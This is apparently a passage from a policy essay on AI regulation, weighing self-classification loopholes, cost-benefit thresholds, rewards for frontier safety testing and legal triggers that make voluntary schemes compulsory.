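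Filing requirements can also favour dishonest companies. In Vietnam, a company that admits its system is medium-risk must notify the ministry, but one that calls the same system low-risk files nothing. Officials who discover a dishonest declaration can order a new classification or suspend the system, but the companies they most need to check have not notified the ministry. Officials would have to find them through complaints, incidents or their own market searches.

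The EU handles part of this better than Vietnam does. A developer can decide that its product poses no significant risk, even if it falls within a listed high-risk field. A program that only detects duplicate job applications might qualify for this exemption, but a tool that profiles applicants can't. The developer must write down its reasons before launch and register the system in an EU database, which the EU confirmed when it simplified the registration form in 2026. Officials can then ask for the assessment, and competitors can see who has claimed the exemption. Vietnam could also make companies in sensitive fields register their low-risk systems.

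A correct classification can also become wrong when a customer changes how it uses the product. If an employer started using a tool for organising staff records to choose whom to dismiss, the vendor might not know. Under Vietnamese law, a business that uses an AI system inherits the original classification, but must work with the supplier to reclassify the system if the business makes changes that create new or higher risks.

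### Rewards at the top

Voluntary measures may in one respect become more useful as risk rises, contrary to what the tier argument implies, because regulators know least about what to require from the most advanced models. There are established ways to test a hiring tool for age bias, but no agreed test for whether a model would escape its developer's control.

When officials don't know which safeguards work, e, the share of the remaining harm that a rule prevents, is lower. Suppose frontier models cause $2 billion of expected harm a year, volunteers cover 70% of it, and a detailed rule would cost $20 million. If officials choose the wrong safeguards and the rule prevents only 2% of the remaining $600 million, it saves $12 million and fails the test. If they know enough to prevent 10%, it saves $60 million and passes. A premature rule could also lock in outdated methods, which this calculation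 leaves out.

Rewards suit this situation because a government can pay for a solution without knowing what it will be. Prizes, research credits and sandboxes could help developers find better tests and safeguards. India's committee uses similar reasoning for AI in general, and hopes that voluntary measures will provide evidence for later rules.

Seger and colleagues give reasons not to rely on rewards alone when the stakes are high. Without government involvement, they argue, developers may not assess risks thoroughly or act on what they find, and may choose friendly outside assessors. They see liability as a complement to regulation, since courts can enforce it only after a model is released, while regulators can require an assessment beforehand.

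These positions are compatible if the duty and the reward apply to different work. Officials who can't specify the right test for loss of control can still require a developer to report which tests it ran and what the results were, which is roughly what the frontier laws do. They can then reward developers that invent better tests. For the CV tool, officials already know enough to require a specific test. Requiring specific tests may therefore be easiest to justify in the middle of the risk range, where the harm is serious and the methods are fairly well understood.

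### Turning a voluntary scheme into a duty

A government can start with a voluntary scheme and announce that it will make the scheme compulsory if too few firms join. This makes the threat of regulation more believable, which theory suggests should lead more firms to volunteer.

Existing AI policies contain only weak versions of this idea. India's committee said that regulators may make some voluntary measures mandatory "as the industry matures", which gives firms no date or target. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to assess whether the voluntary codes of conduct are working, first within two years of the Act's application and then every three years, according to CMS's *Codes of conduct, confidentiality and penalties, delegation of power and committee procedure*. But the Commission doesn't have to do anything if hardly anyone has joined.

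European carmakers went through a similar process with a clearer target, promising in 1998 to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. They missed the target, and in 2009 the EU adopted binding limits. The promise gave regulators a number to judge the industry by, but the switch to binding limits still took more than a decade because nothing in the agreement made it automatic.

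A legislature that wanted a faster change could write the trigger into law at the start. The test suggests where to set it. A rule pays when s is below

1 − C ÷ (H × e)

For the invented medium tier, the threshold is 1 − 10 ÷ 60, or about 83%. If volunteers covered less than 83% of the expected harm by a set date, the duty would begin. For the low tier, the formula gives a negative number, so the duty would never begin, however few firms joined.

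The trigger should depend on the share of CVs that participating vendors screen, not the share of vendors that join. Suppose nine careful vendors each screen 50,000 CVs a year and join the scheme, while one careless vendor screens 550,000 and stays out. Ninety per cent of vendors have joined, but they screen only 45% of the CVs and probably account for an even smaller share of the wrongful rejections. The share of CVs is a reasonable substitute for the share of harm, which nobody can measure directly, but it will make the scheme look better than it is whenever the riskier firms stay out.

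Regulators could also tighten the rules when incidents become more frequent. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market of AI developers with such a regulator. Each month, the regulator can do nothing or take a step such as asking for safety pledges, mandating safety reports, ordering an audit or imposing a fine. In one version, preset incident rates guide its choice, and it must wait at least three months between requests for pledges and ten months between fines. These waits give companies time to respond before the regulator acts again.

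In a real market, a trigger based on reported incidents would give companies a reason to find fewer of them. A careful vendor's reports could bring new duties on the whole industry, and its competitors would resent this. Participation is a safer trigger, as long as somebody checks that members do what they promised. Otherwise the industry could reach 83% participation just by signing up.

The legislature would also have to decide whether the new duty binds every firm or only those outside the voluntary scheme. If it binds every firm, members lose their freedom to choose their own methods because others stayed out, and a firm that expects this may not bother to join. Binding only non-members preserves that freedom and gives firms outside the scheme a strong reason to join. This is usually the better design, provided that membership is demanding enough that firms can't use it to avoid meaningful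 obligations.

A government can also make an individual company's promises legally binding. The European Union's AI Office has the power to do this when it investigates AI systems it supervises. For instance, if the office investigated a chatbot over poor monitoring, the developer might offer to check a sample of conversations every week. Once the office made that commitment binding, the developer would be legally required to carry out the checks.
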